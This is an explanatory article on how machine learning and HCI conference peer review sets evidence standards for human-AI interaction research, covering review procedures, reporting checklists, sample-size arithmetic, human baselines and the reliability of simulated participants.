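# How conference peer review shapes evidence standards for human-AI interaction research

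## How machine learning conferences review papers, and what human-AI interaction research is

In peer review, researchers judge other researchers' work before it is published. In machine learning, most peer review happens at conferences. Authors submit a full-length paper by a fixed deadline, a few volunteers from the field write reviews, the authors reply, and a more senior researcher recommends acceptance or rejection. The best-known general conferences, called "ML venues" here, are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

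These conferences also review research on how people use and oversee AI systems. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* lists "Human interaction in AI systems" among its topics. Reviewers decide case by case how much evidence a claim about people needs, and whether a language model may substitute for human participants.

### Claims about people and the evidence they need

Human-AI interaction research is research that makes claims about people using, judging, trusting or overseeing AI systems. Much of the trouble in reviewing arises because a paper can make such claims without testing anyone.

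Some papers claim that people work better with a system, for example that programmers finish sooner or doctors miss fewer diagnoses. To support this, researchers need to compare people's work on similar tasks with and without the system, randomizing either who uses it or the order of the two conditions, and measure the work itself. Participants' opinions of the tool are weaker evidence, since people can enjoy a tool that slows them down. It also helps to score the system alone, because if it does better than a person using it, the person is making the results worse.

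Other papers claim that people understand a system or rightly trust it. To test whether trust is justified, researchers have to compare each participant's choice to accept or reject an output with whether the output was correct. A questionnaire about trust isn't enough, because the right amount of trust depends on how often the system is correct. To test understanding, researchers can ask participants to predict what the system will do with an input they haven't seen.

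The claim that matters most for safety is that people can catch a system's errors. To test this, researchers need outputs whose errors they know and the participants don't, and they have to count false alarms as well as errors caught. When errors are rare, this takes many judgments. If a system is right nine times in ten and 20 participants check ten outputs each, only about 20 of the 200 judgments concern a wrong output, and a participant who accepts every output is still right about 90% of the time.

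All of these claims call for a human-participant study, in which people use or judge the system and their behavior or answers are the data. Papers often report a human baseline or a proxy evaluation instead. A human baseline is a measured human score on a task, which researchers compare with a model's score. It shows whether the model beats people at the task, but not what people do once they have the model. A proxy evaluation replaces human participants with an automatic metric, a model acting as judge or a simulated user. It costs less than recruiting participants, and it can be good evidence if someone has shown that the proxy agrees with real people on that kind of task, but otherwise the paper assumes what it set out to show.

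### Why conferences carry the weight of journals

In many sciences, researchers present work at a conference before publishing the definitive version in a journal. Computer science conferences instead review full-length papers, usually rank level with or above journals, and are the final place of publication, as Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) explain in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*. Machine learning also has journals, which accept papers on a rolling schedule, and NeurIPS (2026) gave 88 journal papers a place at its December 2026 meeting. The conference's main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions the year before, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

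Acceptance also influences people who can't check the paper themselves. In explaining their submission rules for 2027, the ICLR chairs put filtering a flood of research first among the purposes of review, and improving the work second. They add that review makes findings more credible to non-experts, who base policy and business decisions on them, and that institutions rely on review when awarding jobs, tenure and grants. They say reviewers judge correctness, which is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to verify, and significance, which is entirely subjective.

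Conferences on human-computer interaction (HCI), mainly CHI, UIST and CSCW, have the same standing in their own field. Their reviewers come from a discipline with decades of research on how people use software, so they treat user studies as ordinary evidence and bring expertise to judging how a study was designed. HCI venues also keep their reviews private, while the ML venues now publish many of theirs.

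ML venues draw their reviewers from elsewhere. For example, ICLR requires every submission for 2027 to have an author registered as a reviewer, if any author qualifies. An author qualifies with one paper at any of 25 conferences and journals. The list covers machine learning, language, vision and robotics, but doesn't include CHI, UIST or CSCW. A researcher with ten CHI papers and nothing at a listed venue therefore doesn't qualify, and may be an author on only one submission that has no qualified co-author. The chairs invite suggestions for the list and concede that established interdisciplinary researchers may be more constrained than before. The chairs can still recruit reviewers in other ways, but this requirement won't bring in many people trained to run user studies.

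### One paper from submission to publication

The table follows a hypothetical paper through NeurIPS 2026. The paper presents a tool that highlights doubtful sentences in a chatbot's answers, and claims that readers catch more errors with it. The table uses the NeurIPS calendar for the evaluations and datasets track, and the main track has the same calendar.

| Stage | Who acts | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
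| Submission | Authors | By May 6 |
| Reviews | Usually three or four reviewers | May 29 – June 25 |
| Emergency reviews | Substitute reviewers | July 6 – 13 |
| Initial meta-review | Area chair | July 13 – 22 |
| Rebuttal | Authors | July 22 – 27 |
| Discussion with the authors | Authors, reviewers, area chair | July 27 – August 3 |
| Reviewer discussion | Reviewers, area chair | August 3 – 10 |
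| Final meta-review | Area chair | August 10 – 17 |
| Decision | Area chair, senior area chair, program chairs | Announced September 24 |
| Camera-ready version | Authors | Before the December conference |

Review begins with assigning papers to reviewers. Under the NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook, reviewers bid on the papers they would like to read, and the bids help determine who reviews what. Recent co-authors and colleagues of the authors may not review the paper, and authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Reviewers need not be senior. In 2025, ICML required at least the research experience of a second-year graduate student and two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author, and each reviewer handled around five submissions.

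A paper typically has three or four reviewers (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026, *PaperScorer*), and each works alone at this stage. On the NeurIPS form, a reviewer describes strengths and weaknesses, rates quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The first-round score is the overall score a reviewer gives before seeing any reply from the authors. The main text can be up to nine pages long, and reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material. This could matter a good deal for the highlighting tool, because details such as how the researchers recruited participants and what they told them are often in an appendix.

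Authors also label their contribution, and reviewers adjust their criteria to the label. The main track's labels are general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, and negative results, none of which fits a study of people especially well. The evaluations and datasets track has a label for human-centered and interaction-based evaluation, under which reviewers assess the rigor of user studies and check for ethics approval and fair pay. Reviewers can therefore receive different instructions for the same user study depending on the track.

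The area chair is the senior reviewer who oversees the paper's reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. In 2026, area chairs also began writing a short meta-review before the authors reply, in which they name the concerns that the outcome depends on, as NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* describes. If the area chair in our example writes that the study needs a comparison group, the authors know what to focus on and which complaints they can leave alone.

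Authors then reply to the reviews in a written rebuttal. NeurIPS allows 10,000 characters per review and no revised paper. A July newsletter from NeurIPS (2026) clarified that authors could keep posting replies, including new results, until August 3, just under two weeks after the reviews were released. That is enough time to run a model on another dataset, but recruiting a new comparison group will often take longer, particularly if an ethics board has to approve the change first. ICML also barred revised papers at this stage in 2025. Under its 2026 guide, ICLR let authors upload new versions throughout the discussion, with software marking the changes, though reviewers could ignore versions that departed too far from the original.

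After the author response period ends, the reviewers and the area chair discuss the paper privately. The area chair then writes a final meta-review. An area chair who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers has to justify the decision as thoroughly as a full review. A senior area chair oversees about ten area chairs and compares their decisions, and the program chairs settle the hard cases. NeurIPS nonetheless tells its area chairs that their judgment "largely determines our program".

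Once NeurIPS accepts a paper, its authors prepare the camera-ready version, the final one for publication. They may use a tenth page, and NeurIPS expects them to revise in response to the reviews. The handbook lists no task for reviewers after the decision.

NeurIPS takes about 20 weeks from submission to decision. ICLR is faster. Authors submitted papers for its 2027 conference by September 25, 2026, received reviews on November 5, and should have decisions on December 16, a little under 12 weeks after the deadline.

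In its retrospective on the 2026 cycle, ICLR counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or roughly four reviews per submission and four per reviewer. The chairs rejected 779 submissions for breaking rules, and authors withdrew 5,042. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers and rejected 8,408. It accepted 27.4% of all valid submissions, the rate it reports, and 39% of the papers that stayed in until the decision. Nine years earlier, the conference had 490 submissions in total, according to *Paper Copilot*, Yang, Wei and Pei's (2025) archive of conference reviews.

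### What OpenReview shows and what it hides

The main ML venues run reviewing on the website OpenReview, and each venue decides how much of the record to make public. ICLR, the most open, publishes every submission with its reviews and keeps rejected and withdrawn papers online with their authors' names. NeurIPS publishes reviews of accepted papers, and reviews of rejected papers if their authors opt in within two weeks. ICML kept its reviews private until 2025, then adopted much the same policy as NeurIPS. All three hide reviewers' identities from the public, and NeurIPS and ICLR also keep the reviewer discussion private.

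These policies limit every study that uses the data. Researchers can't learn from NeurIPS or ICML whether lacking a human-participant study gets a paper rejected, because most of the rejected papers are missing. They can properly compare accepted and rejected papers only at ICLR, so much of what is known about reviewing in machine learning comes from that one conference. To study closed venues, Yang and colleagues asked authors to send in the scores they had received and collected 6,584 usable reviews. They acknowledge that authors who volunteer their reviews may differ from those who don't.

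Even ICLR's record is incomplete. When a reviewer changes a score during the discussion, the new score overwrites the old one on OpenReview. A researcher who downloads the page later can't tell whether a 6 was the reviewer's original score or was raised from a 3 after the rebuttal. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by saving timestamped copies during the 2024 and 2025 discussions. The 2026 scores have a different defect because ICLR reset them all to their pre-rebuttal state after reviewers' identities leaked.

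The papers also change. Konan and colleagues had to leave ICLR 2024 out of their dataset because OpenReview held its accepted papers only in camera-ready form. Rao and colleagues had the same problem when they checked reviews for factual mistakes. A reviewer who wrote that an experiment was missing could look careless because the authors had added it after the review. Rao and colleagues therefore read the authors' replies alongside the paper, which works only if the authors mentioned the addition.

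Rao and colleagues also surveyed people involved in ICLR 2025 about open reviewing, and received 2,385 complete responses in August and September 2025. On reviews, 56% wanted release for accepted papers with an opt-in for rejected ones, and another 33% wanted all reviews public. Only 27% would publish every rejected manuscript. About 57% thought open reviewing makes decisions fairer, and 48% felt more incentive to write a good review when it might become public. A third feared they could be identified. A third also agreed that open reviewing pushes authors into unnecessary experiments during the discussion, while 29% disagreed. The survey probably overstates support for ICLR's model, since all the respondents had already taken part in a fully open conference.

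To see whether open reviews are better, the same researchers had a language model grade 4,244 reviews of accepted papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. Grading by a model is itself a proxy evaluation. The model judged 88% of the checkable statements in ICLR reviews correct, against 81% at NeurIPS. ICLR reviews also covered slightly more of each paper's claims, but the two conferences did not differ significantly in how well reviewers backed up their criticisms. The conferences differ in more than openness, so the comparison can't show that openness caused the gap.

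Respondents worried most about resubmission bias, the tendency of reviewers to mark a paper down when they know another venue has rejected it. About four in ten ranked it as the most important effect of publishing rejected papers. Among authors, 28% said they sometimes hold work back from fully open conferences, and more than half of those who gave a reason cited resubmission bias. ICLR's archive of rejected papers, the best available, is therefore missing some papers that their authors thought were likely to be rejected.

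## Evidence from human participants: what the rules ask and what papers report

NeurIPS requires authors to attach a 16-question checklist and rejects papers without one before review. Two of the questions concern research participants. In question 14 of its 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS asks for the full instructions that participants received, with any screenshots, and details of their pay. Question 15 covers the risks to participants and approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews the ethics of research on people. The version in the paper template also covers whether the researchers told participants about the risks.

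Some of these requirements are loose. If an institution has no ethics process, NeurIPS accepts an informal review, such as one by the researchers' peers. Its handbook sets minimum pay at the rate in the region where the work is done, but the checklist guidelines tell authors to pay the minimum wage "in your country". These two rules give very different figures for an American lab that hires annotators in Kenya.

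Both questions protect participants, but a reviewer can't learn much from the answers about the quality of the evidence. NeurIPS doesn't ask how many people took part, how the researchers chose them, or what they compared the system with. It also doesn't ask about preregistration, which means publicly committing to hypotheses and an analysis plan before collecting data. It asks for far more detail about models. Authors have to explain how they split their data and chose their training settings, and say whether the project used more computing power than the reported experiments did, for instance on failed runs. NeurIPS also asks for error bars or significance tests, including for user studies, but the examples of variation in its guidelines all come from training and testing models.

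Suppose the researchers with the highlighting tool from the previous section tried it on 12 colleagues from their own lab, with no comparison group. If they had ethics approval, paid participants fairly and printed their instructions, they could truthfully answer yes to both checklist questions. A reviewer could still object, because the NeurIPS (2026) guidelines have reviewers assess whether claims are "well supported" and whether the methods are appropriate. But the guidelines set no specific standard for studies with people, so the objection depends on the reviewer knowing what to look for. NeurIPS also tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper.

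Authors whose study has no human participants can answer "N/A" to both questions, even when their work is meant to help people. In *ARA*, Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026) present a language-model tool meant to help reviewers judge whether research is reproducible. They ran it on 213 articles from a journal of replication studies, and it reached 61% accuracy on three benchmarks. They answered "N/A" to both NeurIPS checklist questions about human subjects, which is correct under the rules, and they claim only that the tool has the potential to complement human review. But neither question prompts authors to test whether reviewers judge papers better with such a tool.

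Other organizations ask for more. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main language-processing conferences, also asks how researchers recruited participants, whether they obtained consent, and what the participants' basic demographics were. Its questions about participants also don't cover how many there were or what the comparison condition was. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, goes further on human baselines by requiring the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers who have no human baseline must explain why. A conference could add questions like these, and the answers would take a few lines per paper.

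### What papers report about people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) identified 128 papers that had tested an explanation method with people, or 0.7% of the 18,254 it found on explainable AI. Explainable AI is research on making a model's decisions understandable, so most of its papers make at least an implicit claim about people. The researchers worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of scientific papers, then read the 253 papers whose title or abstract also contained a phrase suggesting that people had tested or commented on something. They set aside 16 as off topic and found the 128 among the remaining 237.

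That percentage is almost certainly too low. To match the search, an abstract needed a word such as "human" or "user" just before one of a short list of words, including "test", "evaluation", "feedback" and "interview". "Study" isn't on the list, so the search misses abstracts that mention only a "user study", as well as those that report what 40 radiologists did without using a listed phrase. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers. The total is also too broad, because it includes any paper whose abstract mentions "XAI" or "transparent AI", whether or not the paper proposes an explanation method. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. They also cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI and machine learning conferences, in which one paper in five tested its method with users. One in five is probably the better estimate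 for ML venues.

Of the 237 papers whose abstracts used the language of human testing, only 54% had tested an explanation method with people. Some of the others described their method as explainable by design, and some compared its output with labels people had already written. Not all of them were overclaiming, since "human feedback" in an abstract can refer to the data that trained a model. But a reviewer can't assume from such phrases that anyone tried the method.

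Many of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers didn't give the number of participants, and several relied on two or three experts. Others recruited students for tools meant for pilots or doctors. Suh and colleagues also found many papers that simply asked people whether an explanation was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously bad one, such as a text with grammatical errors. Suh and colleagues don't establish whether papers with human tests appear mostly at HCI venues, where reviewers more often expect such tests.

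In language processing, testing with people is more common, and the main problem is poor reporting. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines papers on systems that write long texts, such as summaries, stories or dialogue. The researchers collected 9,172 papers published at the main language-processing conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used three language models to filter for long-form generation and human evaluation, which left 1,891. They then sampled 356 papers from 2024 and 2025, confirmed that 284 of them qualified, and checked each by hand against 20 reporting criteria, giving credit for even minimal information.

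The researchers expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of the 20 items. The median paper reported seven, only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all of them. Statistical measures such as confidence intervals appeared in 9% of papers, and 19% discussed the limits of their human evaluation. Of the papers that described their annotators, 13% used their own authors as annotators. The individual percentages are approximate, since the coders agreed with the lead researchers on about 81% of yes-or-no questions in a trial round, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain the gap between the median and the expected number.

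The table sets some of these results beside the two checklists.

| Detail about the people | On the NeurIPS checklist | On the language-processing checklist | Share of the 284 papers reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | No | No | 77% |
| Any demographic information | No | Yes | 71% |
| Instructions or guidelines | Yes | Yes | About 50% |
| Recruitment platform | No | Yes | 35% |
| Pay | Yes | Yes | 29% |
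| Ethics approval or exemption | Yes | Yes | 11% |
| Calculation behind the sample size | No | No | 0% |

Papers most often report a detail that neither checklist covers, while ethics approval, which is on both, is among the least reported. Some of these omissions may be legitimate, because some institutions don't require ethics approval for rating text. Failing to report pay is harder to excuse. Authors seem to follow the reporting habits of their field, and the checklists have had little effect on this. Mei and colleagues point out that authors fill in checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely check the answers.

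Human baselines have similar problems. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to review how researchers designed, ran and reported 115 human baselines in evaluations of large AI models. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure the gap between people and models reliably, although developers often use such comparisons to call a model "super-human".

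*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduce tests of visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image. Only 49 included a human baseline, and 28 of those gave a score without saying how many people it came from. One paper stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues note that the original studies may have been careful, but readers cannot tell.

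They then tested how much the missing details matter. Participants answered 960 questions from ten benchmarks, and the researchers varied how long people saw the image and whether they read the question first. Accuracy was 67% when people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. It rose to 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat people in the first condition and six did in the second. This contrast overstates the practical problem, since a normal benchmark wouldn't limit people to 80 milliseconds. But even with unlimited viewing time, showing the question first changed accuracy by five percentage points, which is enough to reverse a close comparison between people and a model.

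A human score means little without a description of the test. On the V\* benchmark, for example, the published human score is 99%, but participants in the experiment scored 61% at best. Both figures could be correct. V\* involves small details in large images, and the participants saw the images at a fixed size and could not zoom in. The researchers also used a sample of the questions and cut each to two answer options.

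### How many participants a study needs

Reporting the number of participants helps only if reviewers can tell whether it is large enough. Suppose people catch 60% of a chatbot's errors unaided, and a new tool raises this to 70%. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the tool, and each person judges one wrong answer. The power of a study is its chance of detecting a real effect, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. They also commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The number of people they need in each group is then

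$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{(0.7 - 0.6)^2} \approx 353$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much individual answers vary, and the denominator is the square of the improvement. The study needs about 706 people in all, or roughly four times as many if the tool helped half as much.

With 20 people per group, the same study would have about a 10% chance of detecting the improvement. It would also exaggerate the benefit whenever it detected one, because with groups this small, a difference must reach roughly 30 points, three times the real effect, to be statistically significant. If authors mostly submit significant results and reviewers mostly accept them, the published studies will make such tools look much better than they are.

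A study needs fewer people when the effect is large. If a tool raised accuracy from 60% to 90%, about 29 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers can also have each participant judge several answers, although ten judgments from one person carry less information than ten from different people. If judgments from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, collecting ten from each participant would cut the requirement from 353 people per group to about 67. Having everyone work both with and without the tool often reduces it further.

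However, when only one answer in ten is wrong, only one of those ten judgments is useful, and the study again needs about 353 people per group. Researchers can plant more errors, but participants who meet errors constantly may become more alert than they would be in ordinary use. A fixed minimum sample size would therefore be a poor rule. Asking authors how small an effect their study could have detected would be more useful.

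In the audit by Mei and colleagues, none of the 284 papers used a power calculation to choose its sample size. Among the papers that gave numbers, the median was three annotators and 170 outputs. Even if the annotators judged 170 outputs from each of two systems and every judgment was independent, the chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% would be about one in two. If the 170 outputs were split evenly between the systems, it would be 28%. Comparing both systems on the same inputs can improve these odds. But collecting more outputs doesn't make up for having only three annotators, who may be enough to decide whether a summary contains a factual error but can't show how readers in general respond to it.

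### The case for testing people

Two position papers published at ICML argue that machine learning should test people and AI systems together much more often. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call such tests "centaur evaluations". They argue that researchers can directly measure qualities such as helpfulness and interpretability only when a person is part of the test, and that these tests can be harder and more realistic than existing ones.

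Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, add that how well a model performs alone can be misleading. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which the most accurate model did not always produce the best results for its user, because people found it hard to predict when a complex model would fail. They also point to tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. That is already a test of a person working with an AI system, and they argue that testing the model alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

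Both papers also argue on economic grounds that comparing AI with people encourages developers to replace workers rather than help them. The argument about measurement, which is the one that matters for peer review, doesn't depend on this economic argument. It depends on how well a model's score when tested alone predicts what people achieve with it. If the score were a reliable predictor, conferences could avoid the expense of human studies.

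Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing*, interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy about how they use benchmarks. Academics generally thought benchmarks were suitable for tracking research progress, but people who had to make product or policy decisions often found them inadequate. A high score wasn't enough to get a model deployed, although a low score could rule it out. The sample was small and all the interviews took place in the United States, so the study can't show how common these views are. It suggests that evidence good enough for a machine learning paper may be too weak for the people who rely on the paper.

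Kulveit and colleagues propose standalone benchmarks for basic screening, simulated people for developing how a system works with its users, and real participants when a system approaches deployment, so that not every new model needs a human study. They also want shared platforms that would spread the cost. HCI has established ways to measure trust and mental effort, but these need surveys or trained observers, which are hard to use on a leaderboard with hundreds of entries.

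### The case for proxies, and how well they track people

One argument for proxy evaluations is that they are cheaper and faster than testing people, which requires researchers to get ethics approval, recruit participants and pay them. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) points out that language models can produce large numbers of responses instantly at almost no extra cost. Researchers can also explore many more versions of a system and, if the model stays available, rerun a proxy under the same conditions, which they can't do with people because no two groups are identical. *ConSim* (2025) uses models in place of users to test explanations of a classifier's decisions at a scale that would be impractical with people. It presents the results as an approximation that can justify a later human study.

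Simulated participants also make large samples easy to get, since 706 of them cost very little, but a larger sample reduces only random error. If simulated users behave differently from people, results from 10,000 of them will be very precise but still wrong about people.

A proxy can be useful without matching people exactly. Suppose people answer 70% of questions correctly with explanation A and 60% with explanation B. A simulator that scores ten points too high on both still ranks A first. It ranks B first only if it overestimates B relative to A by more than ten points. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) sets out such a condition for studies of explanations and compares rankings from 14 models with the results of five human studies.

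Until recently, there was little evidence that simulated users could substitute for human participants. *ConSim* cites work by De Bona and colleagues to support its claim that conclusions from simulated users tend to agree with those from people. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, that work covered a single study in one subject area.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent comparisons. The researchers used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline and retail customer service and a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and quietly changed course instead of objecting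 when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also rated the agents too favorably, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale.

Errors like these can change which system scores best. An agent that is good at getting details from vague customers gains no advantage if every simulated customer is clear from the start. Similarly, a test of a human oversight tool can't show whether a warning helps tired or careless users if the simulated users are always alert and careful.

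Zhou and colleagues combined their measures into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76, while separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with each other. Simulators did worst on how customers write, which has a lot of weight in the index but may not matter for every evaluation. They came closer to people on task success. When the researchers sorted tasks by difficulty, the success rate with the best simulator on this measure differed from the rate with people by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 8 points between groups of people. So a simulator may be adequate for estimating how often an agent completes a task but still be a poor guide to what customers think of the agent.

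*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also compared real and simulated customers on τ-bench's retail tasks, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A paper that used only simulated users could therefore miss the groups that a system serves badly.

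In a smaller study, *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared 30 people with participants simulated by GPT-4o in a test of how well algorithms learned a person's preferred writing style. The model's text and judgments showed signs of bias and lacked depth, so it didn't simulate people accurately. Gröner and Chiou present this as a case study of the difficulties, not a verdict on simulated participants in general.

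Models newer than GPT-4o may do better, but Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models did not reliably behave more like people. Developers train assistants to be clear and helpful, which real customers often aren't. Researchers therefore can't assume that a stronger model is a better stand-in. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* proposes a sensible test in which researchers repeat a human experiment with simulated participants, using the same design and analysis, and see whether the conclusions hold.

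Researchers who use a model as a judge also need human ratings to check it against. About half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read by hand used a model to judge outputs, and a fifth of those had it judge qualities that no person had rated. The share of long-form generation papers at the ACL conference that included human evaluation fell from 66% in 2023 to 44% in 2025, by the same team's automated count. Papers that used human ratings to check a model judge did not report those ratings noticeably better than other papers reported theirs. NeurIPS asks authors, in the last question on its checklist, to describe any language model that is an important part of their method, but not to say whether they compared it with people.

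## How reviewers at human-computer interaction venues judge systems built on language models

Machine learning papers often lack a test with people. Authors at HCI conferences say they have tested their systems with people, but reviewers also want proof that the language model inside the system works. Reviewers usually ask for a technical evaluation, which tests the system's AI component on a set of inputs, separately from any user study.

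For *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo (2026) interviewed 18 authors about writing and reviewing papers on software that queries a language model while it runs, whether the model is the main feature or supports only a single button. By their count, a little over a third of the papers at UIST 2025 presented such a system.

The researchers invited 64 people to be interviewed. Interviews lasted about an hour, though one participant contributed by email. Eight participants were PhD students and four were professors, and the median participant had spent six years in the field. Most had also reviewed papers. The median participant had reviewed ten of this kind, and five senior participants estimated 30 to 40 each. To avoid leading participants, the interviewers used words such as "uncertainty" only after a participant had. Two of the researchers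 went through the transcripts line by line and gave each point a short label, or code, producing 1,458 initial codes for the team to sort into themes. The team also drafted recommendations and sent them to 30 researchers with at least 15 years in HCI, six of whom commented.

All of this is evidence about what authors believe reviewers want. When 14 participants report a demand, that count measures how common the impression is in this group, not how many reviews contain the demand. HCI venues keep reviews private and participants were reluctant to share theirs, so the team obtained only five reviews and two rebuttals, and added four sets of reviews of its own papers. For the rest it relied on people's memories. Authors with a grievance were probably more likely to volunteer, and the team mostly left out reviewers who don't build language-model systems themselves. Arawjo had also published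 a view on the subject, in a widely read 2024 blog post about the harm that some language-model papers do to HCI. The six senior researchers commented on the recommendations, so their approval doesn't confirm the interview findings.

### Why a good user study stopped being enough

In ordinary software, a button does the same thing every time someone presses it. A reviewer can learn what the system does from a description and screenshots, and the main unknown is how people will behave, which a user study addresses. With a language model, the system's behavior is also an unknown, because the model accepts almost any input and can give different outputs for the same input. If 12 people liked a system, the model may work well, or they may have happened to ask for things it does well.

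Participants had other reasons for doubt. One suspected that a successful example in a paper might be the only one that worked "out of a hundred". People may also rate a tool highly because they expect AI to help them (the AI placebo effect) or because they have guessed what the experimenter hopes to find.

A little arithmetic supports the reviewers here. Suppose participants testing the highlighting tool from the earlier sections see 40 answers between them, and the tool marks the right sentences every time. A tool that fails on 7% of answers would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect run:

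$$(1 - 0.07)^{40} \approx 0.055$$

The study can't rule out a failure rate of 7%. With 300 answers and no failures, the same calculation rules out anything much above 1%. Running 300 answers through a model is usually cheap, although someone has to label which sentences are wrong. Both figures hold only if the answers are a fair sample of what users will meet, and they may not be if authors choose easy test inputs.

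Fourteen of the 18 participants thought reviewers now expect a technical evaluation as well as a user study. Twelve had been asked for more detail than other systems papers need, or had asked for it as reviewers. Ten said reviewers want to know why a system needs a language model at all, or recommended that authors explain why. Some reviewers also dismiss a system as a mere "wrapper" around a model, an objection that concerns novelty more than evidence.

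The interviews suggest that some of this suspicion is deserved. Authors commonly tried out prompts by hand and judged the outputs by eye, and seven stopped improving a system once it was good enough for a user study. One recalled that a small prompt change had disrupted a workshop and that the paper never mentioned it. Some were reluctant to describe their trial and error, even to the interviewers, because they feared it would damage their credibility. Harsh reviewing may make this worse by giving authors a reason to leave out failures they expect reviewers to punish.

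Authors have also learned to avoid provoking reviewers. To keep reviewers' attention on the rest of the work, five played down the model in titles, abstracts or introductions, and one didn't mention it until the implementation section. But under CHI 2026's *Papers Review Process*, committee members relied mainly on titles and abstracts to choose which papers they would like to handle, so an author who hides the model there may lose the reviewers best able to judge it.

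Nearly all the participants put their prompts, the written instructions that a system sends to the model, in an appendix. Most disagreed with earlier guidelines to publish every prompt, because a complex system can have hundreds. They would report a prompt if a claim depends on it, if it was hard to get right, or if other researchers could reuse it. These criteria are sensible for a button that summarizes text, but they work less well when the paper claims that a system is reliable, because the authors decide which prompts are important and may leave out the one that fails. Felix Navarro and colleagues also recommend naming the exact model version and describing known failures. An honest list of failures would probably help a reviewer more than a long appendix of prompts.

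### Two ideas of rigor

Ten participants blamed part of the tension on a clash between HCI and more technical fields, especially machine learning and language processing. One who knew both sides compared language processing to climbing a hill and HCI to creating new hills. Researchers trying to beat the best score on a shared benchmark need the exact model, settings and prompts to tell whether a new method did better. HCI researchers more often propose a new way for people to interact with a computer, so it is usually enough that another team could rebuild the interaction with a different model and similar effort. Similarly, UIST 2026's *Call for Participation* makes releasing code optional and bars reviewers from counting it for or against authors.

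Interpretive research fits the benchmark model even less. Researchers interview and observe people to study how they make sense of their situation, and don't expect a second team to reproduce the same numbers. Felix Navarro and colleagues cite a 2024 article by Soden and colleagues, who complained that reviewers of such studies ask for more participants and for statistics on how often coders agreed, whatever the purpose of the research.

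The disagreement is narrower than it sounds because it depends largely on what a paper claims. A paper about a clumsy tool for nurses needs a benchmark if it claims that the tool gets drug doses right, but not if it only describes how nurses work around it. The participants thought that sensitive areas such as health call for full transparency and exact reproduction.

A long technical evaluation does not guarantee a good HCI paper. One junior researcher remembered reviewing a paper that had "literally nothing novel in the interaction" but tested its model extensively on standard metrics. The committee accepted it. The reviewer suspected that the committee member in charge was not an expert in the area, but kept quiet for fear of harming their career.

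A senior industry researcher, whom the team interviewed late in the study partly to check its early findings, mostly welcomed reviewers from machine learning. This participant thought HCI reviewers were not always equipped to judge systems whose output varies, and had invited machine learning researchers to review some of them. The invited reviewers were briefed to concentrate on the application and not to expect the rigor typical of their own venues. The participant made sure each paper also had HCI-trained reviewers, and considered every reviewer's background when summing up the reviews.

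The same researcher pointed out that HCI papers using machine learning had long needed technical evaluations, because authors who train a model have to check that the training worked. Authors who use a ready-made language model can skip the training, which makes it easy to skip the check too. If that is right, reviewers are partly bringing back an old requirement.

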